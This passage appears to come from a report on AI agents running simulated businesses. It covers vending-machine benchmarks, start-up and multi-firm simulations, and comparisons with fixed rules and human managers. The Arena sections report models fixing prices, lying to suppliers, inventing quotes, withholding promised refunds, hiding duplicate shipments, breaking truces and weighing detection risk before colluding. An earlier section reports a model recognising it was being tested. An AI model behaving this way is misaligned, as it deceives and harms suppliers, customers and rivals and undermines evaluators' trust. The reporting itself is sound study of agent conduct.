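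Andon Labs instead fits a straight line to the records, rising by $822 a month, and it fits well. Over such a short period, a straight line and a doubling curve look much alike. The record will reach $63,000 around the end of 2027 if it keeps doubling every seven months, but not until the middle of 2031 if it follows Andon's line. Six records in one year are too few to tell which is right, and both forecasts assume that nothing interrupts progress.

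The trend will probably change. One machine has a limited number of slots and customers, so its takings must level off however clever the agent becomes. Growth could also speed up if a model finds a strategy that all the earlier ones missed.

Chance alone will also sometimes produce a new leader, because the leaderboard compares more than 60 models with five or six runs each. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.7 by only $245, while the ranges around their averages were $2,094 and $1,181, so the older model may be better at running the business. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Astra is also smaller than Astra's range.

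The software around a model can also affect its score. Willison noted that Astra scored 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI 3 with software OpenAI built for it, but only 62.7% with the benchmark's default software. Andon's software is fairly plain, and a better version might raise the vending scores even if the models didn't improve.

### Newer models that earned less

Progress looks much less steady within a single company. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 both scored below the older Opus 4.7, and neither was in the top ten in September 2026, when the tenth-place score was $7,343. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged $5,422, slightly less than Gemini 3 Pro's result ten months earlier. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, $1,947 less than Opus 5.

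Scores for other companies' models rose more steadily. According to Andon Labs, Grok 4.3 lost nearly all its starting money, finishing the year with an average of $35, while Grok 4.7 reached $10,537 and became the first Grok model to beat the newest Claude Opus. GPT-6 Sol earned 1.5 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Bargaining more honestly may have led Opus 4.8 to pay more and score lower, but honesty evidently does not stop a model from doing well. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes Opus 4.8 as having largely dropped the deceptive negotiating tactics of its predecessors. Those tactics returned in Fable 5, which did not do well either. GPT-6 Astra never lied, in Andon's account, and made more money than any Claude model.

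Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, came twelfth with $9,628. According to 新智元's summary of Andon's post explaining the result, the model recognised the test and even recalled from the Vending-Bench paper that every product has a reference price, an elasticity and a base level of sales. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a trap, and it treated customers' complaints as part of the test. It was partly right, since Andon did design the suppliers to fail and the customers to complain.

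Fable 5.2 placed only small orders, so it missed bulk prices. It also bargained weakly and paid 40% more than necessary for its goods. In the $2 drink example, buying at $1.40 instead of $1 would cut the daily profit from $10 to $6. Andon said this reluctance to take risks explained only part of the poor score, and the model also had trouble keeping track of things.

Recognizing the simulation can make a model's score misleadingly high or low. A model that remembers how the simulated customers behave could use that knowledge to set prices and get a higher score without being better at running a business. Fable 5.2 seems to have lowered its own score by guarding against the examiner instead of buying cola in bulk. As more models learn about Vending-Bench from their training data, changes in their scores will be weaker evidence of how they would run a business they had never read about. Andon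 could reduce the problem by changing the market's hidden rules each year and keeping the new ones private.

### Compared with other measures of progress

The evaluator METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, while the vending record tripled.

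Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen even faster. The index gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is judged at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, more than 16 times as high.

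The three rates are not directly comparable, because a model that can write software for twice as long without a mistake will not make twice as many sales from the same vending machine. The models' rankings are more informative. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra, but in the vending simulation Astra made 61% more money than Fable 5.2. A freelance project is closer to a bounded task, because the client has described the finished product, whereas the vending agent has to decide for itself, for a year, which risks are worth taking. An owner choosing an AI manager therefore can't assume that the model that does best on set assignments will also make the most profit.

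### Suppliers who take the agent's word

One objection to these scores is that simulated suppliers may be too easy to persuade. In September 2026 Andon Labs described a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 paid one supplier $1.35 for a can of soda, then told another it was paying $1.00, a discounted price it had asked for but not received. The second supplier matched the $1.00 price, which was 26% less than the model had been paying.

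A real wholesaler might have asked for an invoice, checked the price against its own costs, called a colleague or refused to deal with the customer again. GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' emails in the first version, and a language model presumably still writes them in the second. If so, the agent is bargaining with the same kind of system that gave 25% off to nearly everyone in Anthropic's office. A model could then rank higher on the leaderboard by learning what persuades other models, which would help much less in a real market.

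Andon has made some effort to prevent this by including dishonest suppliers that try to cheat the agent and honest ones that resist low offers. Human sales representatives also sometimes match a rival's price without proof, so it is unclear how much the scores depend on gullible suppliers. Andon could test this with its existing software by replaying the same year with suppliers that match a rival's price only when they see the invoice, and checking whether the models' ranking changes.

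The simulated customers may help even more. Every sensible product in Vending-Bench has a base level of sales, so people buy from the machine each day as long as it stocks something they want at a fair price. Luna's shop and Mona's café had no such guarantee. Neither did the 15 online businesses that AI agents invented and ran with real money for Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in the week before its results came out in December 2026. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three recent models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, started five businesses each, with $1,000 per business. All 15 lost money, and together they made only 12 sales.

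Seventy-seven hours is far too short to judge a new company, but GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89, without making any sales. It lost less mainly because it spent less, with only $65 per business going to advertising. In the vending simulation, an agent that limits its spending this way earns less than its rivals, because the simulation already provides customers.

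## Can models run a simulated company better than a fixed rule or a human?

Andon's vending leaderboard compares models with each other and with a theoretical ceiling, so it doesn't show whether a model would do better than a few lines of code or an experienced manager. Several research groups have built simulated companies where models can be compared with one or the other. Fixed rules still beat most of the models, although the best models of autumn 2026 beat some of the rules. The comparisons with people are older and used weaker models.

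### A software start-up with hidden customers

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts each model in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. The model starts with $1 million and no customers, and its goal is to have as much cash as possible after 500 simulated days. If the balance falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends. The model works by writing and running code. It has 34 tools for jobs such as setting prices, buying advertisements and negotiating with large customers, and it can search the company's database.

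The simulated customers belong to 26 groups. Each customer has a maximum price and a minimum acceptable quality, which rises with the price. Customers subscribe if the product meets that minimum, and they cancel on a later billing day if no plan meets it any longer. The agent never sees these preferences and has to infer them from sales, cancellations, support requests and complaints on a simulated social network.

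Each day's change in cash is the company's revenue from subscriptions and advertisements inside the product, minus its spending. The company pays for server capacity, computing for each unit of use, customer support, product development, advertising, each new sales lead, market research and longer research projects.

This sum is simple, but the costs and the income come at different times. The company pays for an advertisement upfront, while the customer it attracts pays monthly and may leave after the first bill. Research projects finish on unpredictable dates, competitors keep raising the quality that customers expect, and the economy moves between growth and recession. A vending agent, by contrast, can repeat the same profitable order for months once it finds a good supplier. In the start-up, even the most successful run had only $626,000 left on day 30.

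Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each and ranked them by their best run. Claude Fable 5 finished with $12.63 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.31 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.40 million. No other model finished above the $1 million it started with. The next best, Qwen 3.7 Max, had $365,000 left, and four models went bankrupt in all three runs.

Ranking the models by their best run overstates how well they usually did. Sol's other two runs ended in bankruptcy around day 190, so its average was about $3.8 million. GPT-5.5 held $6.58 million at one point but had $33,000 at the end of its best completed run. Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 never went bankrupt, but each lost more than 60% of its money even in its best run.

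The score also counts only cash, so a model can score well even if its company has no customers left. In their best runs, Opus 4.8 lost its last customer around the middle of the simulation and Sol had none by day 420. Of the three models that made money, only Fable 5 still had a working business in the final week.

### A rule with inside information

The rule-based baseline finished with $15.76 million, more than any model. It keeps the prices of its three plans fixed at $12, $25 and $55. It focuses on one group of customers, spending $6,000 a day on improving the product for them and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising to them. It spends another $200 a day on general development, and stops all this spending if cash falls to $100,000. It also spends five cents a day per subscriber on operations, with a minimum of $100, and adjusts server capacity by at most one step a week. It doesn't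 do market research, read complaints or negotiate.

The fixed rule, a page of code, did better than the best AI model, but the comparison was unfair to the models. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of the rule in the same simulated world that the models faced and reported the best, whereas a real owner can't test strategies on the next 500 days before choosing one. The rule also used the simulator's own table of which advertising channel works best for each group, which the models had to work out from sales data.

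A simple strategy worth nearly $16 million existed in that simulated world, and no model found it in three attempts. The result doesn't establish whether anyone could have picked that strategy in advance. To find out, the researchers would have to choose the rule in some simulated worlds and test it in others, without the advertising table.

They also estimated that a near-perfect manager could earn about $2.2 billion, but this is a very rough ceiling. To get it, they added up what all 26 groups would pay at the highest prices the market would bear, subtracted costs, and roughly halved the result to allow for delays and lost customers.

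In another test, Chen and colleagues told the models to maximise cash over only 50 days, and none finished above its starting balance. They took this as a sign that models are weak at short-term goals too. But perhaps no investment in a new product pays for itself within 50 days, in which case the best strategy is to spend almost nothing and finish just below $1 million. The rule's balance after 50 days would have been a better standard than the starting balance.

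### Eight firms in one market

*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) made models compete directly, whereas the programmed competitors in the start-up simulation raise customers' expectations but do not run companies. Eight firms start with $500,000 each and the same stock, and sell three products to the same customers for 500 days. Each manager sets its firm's prices, stock levels and budgets every simulated week. There are about 690 chances of a sale each day. Customers weigh price, quality, service and how well they know each firm, and they can buy nothing. If one firm cuts its prices, the others usually lose sales.

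A firm's score is its final cash plus what its leftover stock would fetch in a clearance sale, minus its starting value of $516,000.

Yan and colleagues first ran a market with eight models as managers, then ran it again with a fixed rule in place of one model. The other seven models stayed in place and could react. Comparing the two markets shows how much more the model earned than the rule did in the same firm, and how much the swap changed the other seven firms' results. They did this for every model in three versions of the economy, which gave 27 markets and 24 results for each manager.

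| Manager | Mean score | Bankruptcies | Bankruptcy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +$116,940 | 0 of 24 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +$98,440 | 0 of 24 | 0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +$8,040 | 0 of 24 | 0% |
| Fixed rule | −$47,300 | 0 of 24 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −$114,500 | 1 of 24 | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$119,790 | 0 of 24 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −$159,330 | 3 of 24 | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −$314,360 | 3 of 24 | 12.5% |
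| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −$434,880 | 9 of 24 | 37.5% |

Three models beat the fixed rule and five did worse. Astra made a profit in all 24 of its markets and Sol in 23. Qwen lost money in 13, so its small average profit may be luck.

Some bankruptcies were sudden. In one market, Doubao raised its stock targets for two products to 10,000 units each. The firm spent $469,372 on stock the next day, which left it with $57, and went bankrupt four days later, 93 cents short. It still had goods that would have fetched about $150,000 in a clearance sale. In another market, DeepSeek V4 Pro set budgets of $75,000 a day for development and $63,450 a day for marketing with $339,000 in the bank. The money ran out in three days, before the model's next weekly decision. The tools take amounts in cents, so the model may have added two zeros by mistake.

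Yan and colleagues also tested an inactive manager, which left the starting prices and stock targets unchanged for all 500 days. They ran this test in only one version of the economy, once for each model the inactive manager replaced. Six models did better than the inactive manager, but Sonnet 5 did about $132,000 worse and Doubao about $338,000 worse.

### One firm's gain and its rivals' losses

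When Sol takes over a firm from the rule, that firm's score rises by an average of $131,550. The seven rivals' scores fall by a combined $221,220, so the eight firms together end up about $90,000 worse off. An investor with equal shares in all eight would therefore prefer the rule.

Astra gained slightly less for its own firm, $116,360, but its rivals' combined score rose by $350,330. When Astra replaced the rule, its rivals lost about $437,000 in revenue but cut their spending by more, about $793,000. Sol took more orders than Astra did, and Sol's rivals lost $1.07 million in revenue while saving $882,000.

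It isn't clear why the rivals spent so much less when Astra was in the market, because all seven were also reacting to each other. The results also varied widely around the averages. Sol's rivals did worse in two versions of the economy and better in the third. In the economy where Yan and colleagues tested the inactive manager, the rivals did about $152,000 worse with Astra than with the inactive manager. Astra's effect on its competitors therefore depends partly on which manager it replaces.

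The firms in this market could not message each other, so Sol's rivals lost money through ordinary competition. A profit score for one firm would not show these losses, because it counts a sale taken from a rival the same as a sale to someone who would otherwise have bought nothing.

### Why GPT-5.6 Sol lost to one rule and beat another

Sol's best run in the start-up simulation ended $4.4 million behind the rule, but in the eight-firm market Sol beat the rule by an average of about $146,000. The same model took part in both, so progress in AI can't explain the difference.

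The rule in the eight-firm market was a weaker opponent. Yan and colleagues also chose it from 24 versions, but they used different versions of the economy from those in the main test. It has no inside information about advertising and splits its budget equally between three channels. They also selected it in markets where every rival was a fixed rule, and a policy that suits one set of competitors can fail against another. In a final check in three more markets with only fixed-rule rivals, it made an average profit of about $79,000, but it lost $47,300 against the models.

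The start-up also had much more room to grow. The rule there increased its starting money almost 16-fold, while in the eight-firm market even Astra's average gain was less than a quarter of its firm's starting value. Steady investment in one group of customers probably matters more in the start-up, and reacting to competitors in the eight-firm market.

The scaffolds differed as well. In the start-up, Sol could write and run programs. In the eight-firm market, it could search its records but not run programs, and it had at most 32 replies per simulated week. These differences could greatly affect the results. When Chen and colleagues ran Sol in OpenAI's coding software, Codex, it took fewer steps per simulated day and earned less. Fable 5 also did worse in Anthropic's equivalent, Claude Code.

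A third experiment shows how much the competitors alone can change a ranking. *ERPBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the same 100 problems in running a cereal manufacturer. Each model first faced five rule-based competitors, and then all six competed with each other. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best against the rule-based competitors, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best against the other models. The two tests had the same winner on only 21 of the 100 problems. Chance alone would give about 17 matches if each model were equally likely to win.

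Sol can beat a rule chosen without knowing the market it would face, but it has not matched one chosen with hindsight. A claim that a model "beats a fixed rule" is hard to interpret without knowing what the rule was, how its designers chose it and who else was in the market.

### Twenty vending machines

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares models with a fairer rule, which uses only information that the models can also see. The agent manages 20 vending machines in places such as factories, campuses and offices for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan. It chooses from 1,372 products and orders them into a shared warehouse. Moving them to the shelves requires a visit, which costs 35 yuan per machine per day. The simulated demand is based partly on six months of sales records from 99 real machines.

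This rule also learns as it goes. It estimates demand from the past 30 days and weighs the cost of running out against the cost of storing goods or throwing them away. It restocks each machine once a week and tests small price changes to find which ones raise profit.

GPT-6.1 Sol finished with an average of 309,350 yuan over three runs, while the rule finished with 210,970. The other four models did worse than the rule: GLM-5.3-Flash averaged 148,430, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 133,920, Claude Sonnet 5.5 103,040 and Kimi K3 91,520. Of the models' 15 runs, only Sol's three beat the rule, though every run made a profit.

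Sol chose products slightly less well than the rule and set prices much worse. Shi and colleagues estimated that better prices for the same stock would have earned it another 30 yuan per machine per day, or about 109,000 yuan over the whole simulation. But Sol kept its machines 89% full on average, compared with 65% for the rule, and fuller machines attract more customers in this simulator. That probably explains much of its 98,000-yuan lead. Sol cost roughly $240 per run, or about 1,700 yuan, which is small compared with that lead.

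The weaker models made basic mistakes in managing stock. After reading that the warehouse held 4,701 items, Kimi K3 planned 49 deliveries to the machines, but the simulator rejected all of them because the warehouse did not have enough of the particular products in the plan. In another run, it ordered 80 more units of a product although it already had 2,158 and had sold none for a month. DeepSeek sent someone back to a campus machine to add four items the day after a previous visit. The return trip cost 35 yuan, and the machine had earned only about 5 yuan between the two visits.

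### Against people

In 2024, researchers at the University of Cambridge and their colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o against 344 human players, who were students and senior bank executives. Hamza Mudassir, Kamal Munir, Shaz Ansari and Amal Zahra described the experiment in Harvard Business Review, in *AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs*. Each player ran a car company in a simulation of the American market and tried to raise its value without losing the confidence of a virtual board.

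GPT-4o beat the best human players on most measures, including market share and profitability, but the virtual board fired it sooner than the best students. GPT-4o had pursued growth and profit as hard as it could until a sudden shock, modelled on the Covid-19 pandemic, disrupted demand and prices. The best students had kept less stock and avoided rigid contracts, so they could adapt. The top executives made the same mistake as GPT-4o, so the difference was not simply between humans and the model. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of how today's models would do.

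*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether models prepare for a downturn. The agent is chief financial officer of a consumer lender for 132 simulated months. Each month it can do only one of three things: update the accounts, ask investors or lenders for money, or wait. New money can take up to six months to arrive. If cash falls below zero, the company fails and the score is zero. If the company survives, the score is its remaining cash plus five times its final year's revenue, minus a small penalty for each tool use.

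Two experienced finance professionals played the same simulation. Both survived, with an average score of $152.2 million. Only 16% of the model runs survived. The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, survived four times out of five and averaged $78.8 million.

The professionals updated the accounts in 94% of months. They each asked for money only four or five times and usually got it. They built up a large reserve in the first 20 months, before the economy worsened. Most of the models still had little cash at that point and failed between months 40 and 60. GPT-5.4 waited in 99% of months and ran out of money every time. Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger version of the best model, made many forecasts but never updated the accounts they should have been based on.

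The spread in the two professionals' results implies that one borrowed about $152 million and the other almost nothing. Both strategies worked because both players had a reserve before the recession.

Two people are too few to represent human managers in general. Han and colleagues also asked two finance experts, with the same years of experience as the players, to check complete runs of the simulator. If the experts were also the players, they may have known that a recession was coming, because the economy follows the same path in every run. The models date from early 2026 or before, and several were small. The result is good evidence that those models managed a reserve badly, but not that a finance director would beat GPT-6 Astra today.

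### What separated good runs from bad ones

Spending in line with demand seems to matter more than selling as much as possible. In the eight-firm market, Sol sold 28% more goods than Astra on average but made less profit, because it spent more than twice as much on marketing and more on extra capacity. Astra repeatedly compared its stock and capacity with sales. In one run, its firm could already handle 25 more orders a day than it was getting, so Astra cancelled an expansion after a week and got back $6,600.

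Chen and colleagues asked each model running the start-up to forecast every week how much cash it would have four weeks later. In the first month, the strongest models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, made much smaller errors than three models that went bankrupt in every run. Fable 5 also wrote a program that estimated its final balance under several assumptions about how many customers would leave. The comparison covers only five models, so it can't show how much of the difference in profit came from better forecasts.

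Good managers also revise their plans. Fable 5 was still changing its strategy late in its best run, whereas Opus 4.7 soon settled into cutting costs and waiting. In the vending network, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send out more units than the warehouse had, corrected the order, and then made the same four mistakes five days later. Average daily profit was lower towards the end than near the beginning in 13 of 15 runs across the five models in that test, though changes in demand may explain some of the decline.

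Notes help an agent retain what it has learned. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models run a simulated start-up for a year while seeing only their last 20 turns and a notebook they kept. Notebook use was the best predictor of success. About a third of the simulated clients offered attractive contracts and then secretly increased the work, so the company missed its deadline and paid a penalty. Failing to identify these clients accounted for 47% of bankruptcies. In two-thirds of runs the model's notes had no list of clients to avoid, without which a model may accept another contract from a client that has already cheated it.

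The fixed rule in the first start-up simulation won without forecasting or revising its plan. The researchers had done that work for it by testing 24 versions in the same world and keeping the best one. A manager who gets only one attempt has to forecast and make corrections along the way.

### What the simulations leave out

The first start-up simulation represents a product as a single number for quality. An agent can pay to raise the number but can't come up with an idea for a better product. Chen and colleagues also left out legal compliance, security and raising money from investors. Yan and colleagues left out loans, employees and regulation. The simulated finance chief has no board or department heads to persuade.

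These omissions remove many of the problems that arose in Andon's real businesses. Luna had to decide what kind of shop would attract people in Cow Hollow, and later what to do about an employee who kept arriving late. The simulated managers get a business that already has a market, workers who always turn up, and customers who can't send forged board minutes.

Even a simulator built on real data depends on its designers' assumptions. Shi and colleagues tested their demand model against eight weeks of held-out sales, and it predicted the total to within 0.7%. But they assumed the figures for how customers respond to price changes and did not test them. The simulator may therefore predict a machine's sales well at normal prices but poorly when an agent raises them.

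All these simulations also have a final day, whereas a goal such as "make a profit" is open-ended. An agent that knows when it will be scored can stop investing shortly beforehand. In one of its eight-firm markets, Astra set all its stock targets to zero on day 490, bought nothing more and sold off its remaining stock. Its cash rose by about $34,000 in the last ten days. This was right under the rules, but a real shop run this way would have opened on day 501 with 53 items left to sell and none on order.

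## What will models do to rivals, suppliers and customers for profit?

A model that runs a simulated vending machine alone deals with suppliers and customers but has no competitors. Andon Labs added competitors in a second version of the test, Vending-Bench Arena. Since early 2026, models in the Arena have fixed prices, invented offers from rival suppliers and promised refunds they never paid. The worst offenders have usually not won. Some of the newest models no longer fix prices but still lie to suppliers.

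### Several machines at one address

Each agent in the Arena manages its own machine at the same location. Andon Labs lets the agents trade and work together but scores each one separately. They can email and send money to each other. In the July 2026 round, according to TechFeed, the agents knew that their rivals were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine.

The system prompt tells each agent to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance after a year. An agent can email the site's management to complain about a rival, but TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that every complaint got the same automatic reply, saying the report "may or may not be acted upon", and that nobody ever intervened.

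The simulated customers nearly always buy the cheapest option. A machine that charges a few cents more than a competing machine can lose most of its sales, so every agent has a reason to agree on prices with the others.

Models often recall prices incorrectly, which makes it hard to tell a lie from a mistake. In its September 2026 tests, Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's written reasoning showed that it had made the number up.

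### A cartel at $2.50

Claude Opus 4.6 played against Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. According to the blog Claude World, Opus 4.6 proposed common prices of $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, and all three rivals agreed. "My pricing coordination worked!" it wrote. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* mentions only one rival in the agreement on water. It also reports that when the OpenAI model's machine ran out of Kit Kats, Opus 4.6 raised its own Kit Kat price by 75%. Charging more when a competitor has run out is hard dealing but legal, unlike agreeing with the competitor on what to charge.

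Opus 4.6 also lied to its suppliers. It told one that it was a loyal customer ordering more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", but it had bought from others and placed only one more order with that supplier. The supplier cut its price by 40%. In the earlier example of a $2 drink, a cut that size raised profit far more than changing the selling price did.

When a customer asked for a refund on an expired Snickers bar, Opus 4.6 agreed to pay, then decided that "every dollar matters" and kept the money.

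Its successor, Opus 4.7, behaved in much the same way and lost to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both models received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items, and GPT-5.5 paid them all while Opus 4.7 paid none. Opus 4.7 also invented price quotes when it bargained with suppliers, while GPT-5.5 cited real ones. Andon's one reservation about GPT-5.5 was that it had joined some price cartels, though in the games Andon reported in June, GPT-5.5 turned down every invitation to join one.

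### Better behaviour and worse business

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model no longer showed most of these behaviors. Andon found no lies to suppliers and no attempts to control a competitor's supplies. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often than earlier models. It also earned much less and lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the Arena.

Opus 4.8's honesty probably lost it some money in bargaining, since Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. But many of Opus 4.8's mistakes had nothing to do with honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it paid more than $9,000 for a worthless "membership", which is more than Opus 4.6's average year-end balance. It left its machine mostly empty. It also priced Coke well above its rivals and kept the price there after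 sales had stopped, because it considered this "premium positioning".

Opus 4.8 also rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run. Andon suspected that too much reasoning hurt its performance, because at the highest reasoning setting it filled its context window more often, and the software had to compress its history into a summary. It did much better at a lower setting, which a change in honesty would not explain.

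When Opus 4.8 did join a cartel, it first considered whether anyone might report it. It decided that price coordination did not break the simulation's rules, agreed to take part and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It threatened rivals that broke the agreed price with a price war. In another case it declined to collude because doing so was "risky and probably against the rules".

Andon concluded that fear of punishment held Opus 4.8 back more than moral objections did. In the same situation, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written that "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion". The contrast is suggestive at best, because a model's stated motives may not be its real ones. If the contrast is real, it matters a good deal. The Arena had no penalty, and a model that behaves well only because it expects one will behave worse once it learns that there is none.

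### Fable 5's excuses

Claude Fable 5, which Andon tested in June 2026, returned to the older behavior. In five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 sometimes accepted, but Fable 5 still finished last.

Five games is a small sample, so Andon Labs also compared the two Claude models in other business simulations that it uses internally. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Fable 5 sent its competitors about six times as many emails, which may partly explain the difference. But the proportion of those emails that tried to coordinate with a competitor was also more than double that of Opus 4.8.

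In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered a pricing agreement with a rival called Owen on the grounds that it could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". It also planned to sell stock to a struggling competitor to lock him into "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". This plan is close to the behaviour expected from Omohundro's argument, since control over a rival's supplies is useful to almost any business that wants more profit, though a wholesaler without AI might also try it.

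Fable 5 refused, however, when Andon tried to get it to commit insurance fraud. Andon doubted that insurance fraud is any worse than price-fixing, and speculated that the model avoids whatever is easy to detect. Another possible explanation is that bluffing over prices is so common in human writing that a model trained on that writing treats it as normal business, while insurance fraud nearly always appears there as a crime. Andon could test these explanations by offering the model a fraud that nobody could discover and seeing whether it still refuses.

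### Opus 5 came second

In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six games. It also broke 11 truces with its rivals, compared with two by Sol and one by Kimi. At one point it recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against it, but it later proposed price floors or suggested that the machines divide the products between them to avoid competing. According to Vending Times, it also became a wholesaler to its rivals and used discounts to pressure them.

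Several news reports gave the wrong result for this contest. Vending Times and TechRepublic both presented $11,182, Opus 5's solo score, as its balance after a year of competition. In the Arena, Sol won with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi with about $3,200. TechRepublic did report Sol's win further down in the same article.

The model that broke the most promises made less money than a model that broke far fewer. In the mistaken version it made the most money, which changes the lesson.

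The 11 broken truces are also hard to interpret without knowing how many truces each model made. A model that breaks 11 of 50 truces is more reliable than one that breaks 2 of 2.

### Why Sol broke its own deal

Sol also acted in bad faith. According to Reece (2026), who retells an episode from TechCrunch's report, the machines were all paying $1.50 for a bottle of drink. Sol proposed that nobody sell one for less than $2.15 and promised that they would all sell out at a profit within a couple of days. After the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

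To see what Sol stood to gain by undercutting the other machines, suppose 90 people a day want a bottle, and they always buy from the cheapest machine or split evenly between machines that charge the same. If all three machines charge $2.15, each sells 30 bottles at a margin of 65 cents and makes $19.50 a day. If Sol alone charges $2.14, it sells all 90 at a margin of 64 cents and makes $57.60, nearly three times as much, while the others make nothing.

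The deal is no more attractive to a machine whose rival has already cheated. Against a rival at $2.14, a machine that keeps to the floor sells nothing, while one that goes down to $2.13 makes $56.70. Whatever the others charge that day, each machine does better by undercutting them. (A machine that holds fewer than 90 bottles would gain less, because it would sell out first.)

The others can retaliate the next day, though. Suppose they do, and the price immediately falls to $1.51 and stays there, and each machine makes 30 cents a day. Over two days, Sol would earn $39.00 by keeping the deal and $57.90 by breaking it on the first day. Over three days, keeping it would earn slightly more, $58.50 against $58.20. Over 30 days, keeping it would earn $585 and breaking it about $66. Sol had offered a deal that would last a couple of days, so it had little future profit to lose.

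The game's fixed end adds to the temptation to cheat, because nobody can retaliate after the last day of the year. If all the agents expect cheating on that day, they have no reason to hold back the day before either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, so the deal collapses on the first day. This assumes perfectly rational players, which Sol's rivals evidently were not, because they accepted the deal and believed it. A real shop has no known last day, which would make a cartel between real AI-run shops more stable than one in the Arena.

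Customers are better off when a cartel breaks than when it lasts. At the agreed minimum price, they paid 65 cents above cost for each bottle. Sol's betrayal saved them one cent, while a full price war would have saved them 64. The number of broken truces therefore measures how far competitors can rely on a model, but it is a poor measure of harm to the public. In most countries, the agreement itself is illegal, whether or not anyone keeps it.

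### The September round

Andon's next Arena round, published on 24 September 2026, tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7. None of them fixed prices. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times over four games and rejected it each time, whereas Opus 5 had formed six cartels in six games.

All three lied to suppliers. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had really agreed by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its previous distributor's prices. It also said the distributor had supplied it for months, when it had been about three weeks. Grok 4.7 asked one wholesaler to lower a price from $2.55 to $2.45, and two steps later told another supplier that it was already paying $2.45.

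GPT-6 Sol was the first OpenAI model Andon had seen lie to a supplier. It also kept goods nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 received some shipments twice and wrote a policy of hiding the duplicates into its notes. Such a policy can affect every later delivery, just as the instruction to look up prices affected every later quote in Anthropic's office shop.

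The table sets out the average balances from the two latest rounds, with the conduct that Andon reported.

| Round | Model | Average balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | about $7,400 | Proposed a price floor and undercut it, broke 2 truces, paid refunds |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | about $7,000 | Cartels in all 6 games, broke 11 truces, paid almost no refunds |
| July | Kimi K3 | about $3,200 | Broke 1 truce |
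| September | GPT-6 Sol | $10,530 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $8,094 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds |
| September | Grok 4.7 | $7,930 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |

### Does misconduct pay?

Some of the misconduct clearly increases profit within the simulation. When a supplier cuts its price by 40% because of an agent's false promise, the agent saves simulated money and faces no penalty afterwards.

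Opus 5 gained little by refusing refunds. Over six games in July, it refunded customers $8.54 in total, or about $1.40 a game, while Sol refunded $655, or about $109 a game. Matching Sol's refunds would have reduced Opus 5's final balance by about 1.5%, from $7,000 to roughly $6,900. Opus 5 ignored nearly every customer who complained, and Sol still won by about $400.

In one run, Opus 5 saw no clear penalty for ignoring refund emails and reasoned that doing so would save money and tokens. This may well be correct in the simulation. In a real shop, a customer who paid by card can ask the bank to reverse the payment, and the bank may also charge the shop a fee. Other customers will buy their next drink elsewhere. A simulation without these consequences overstates how profitable it is to mistreat customers.

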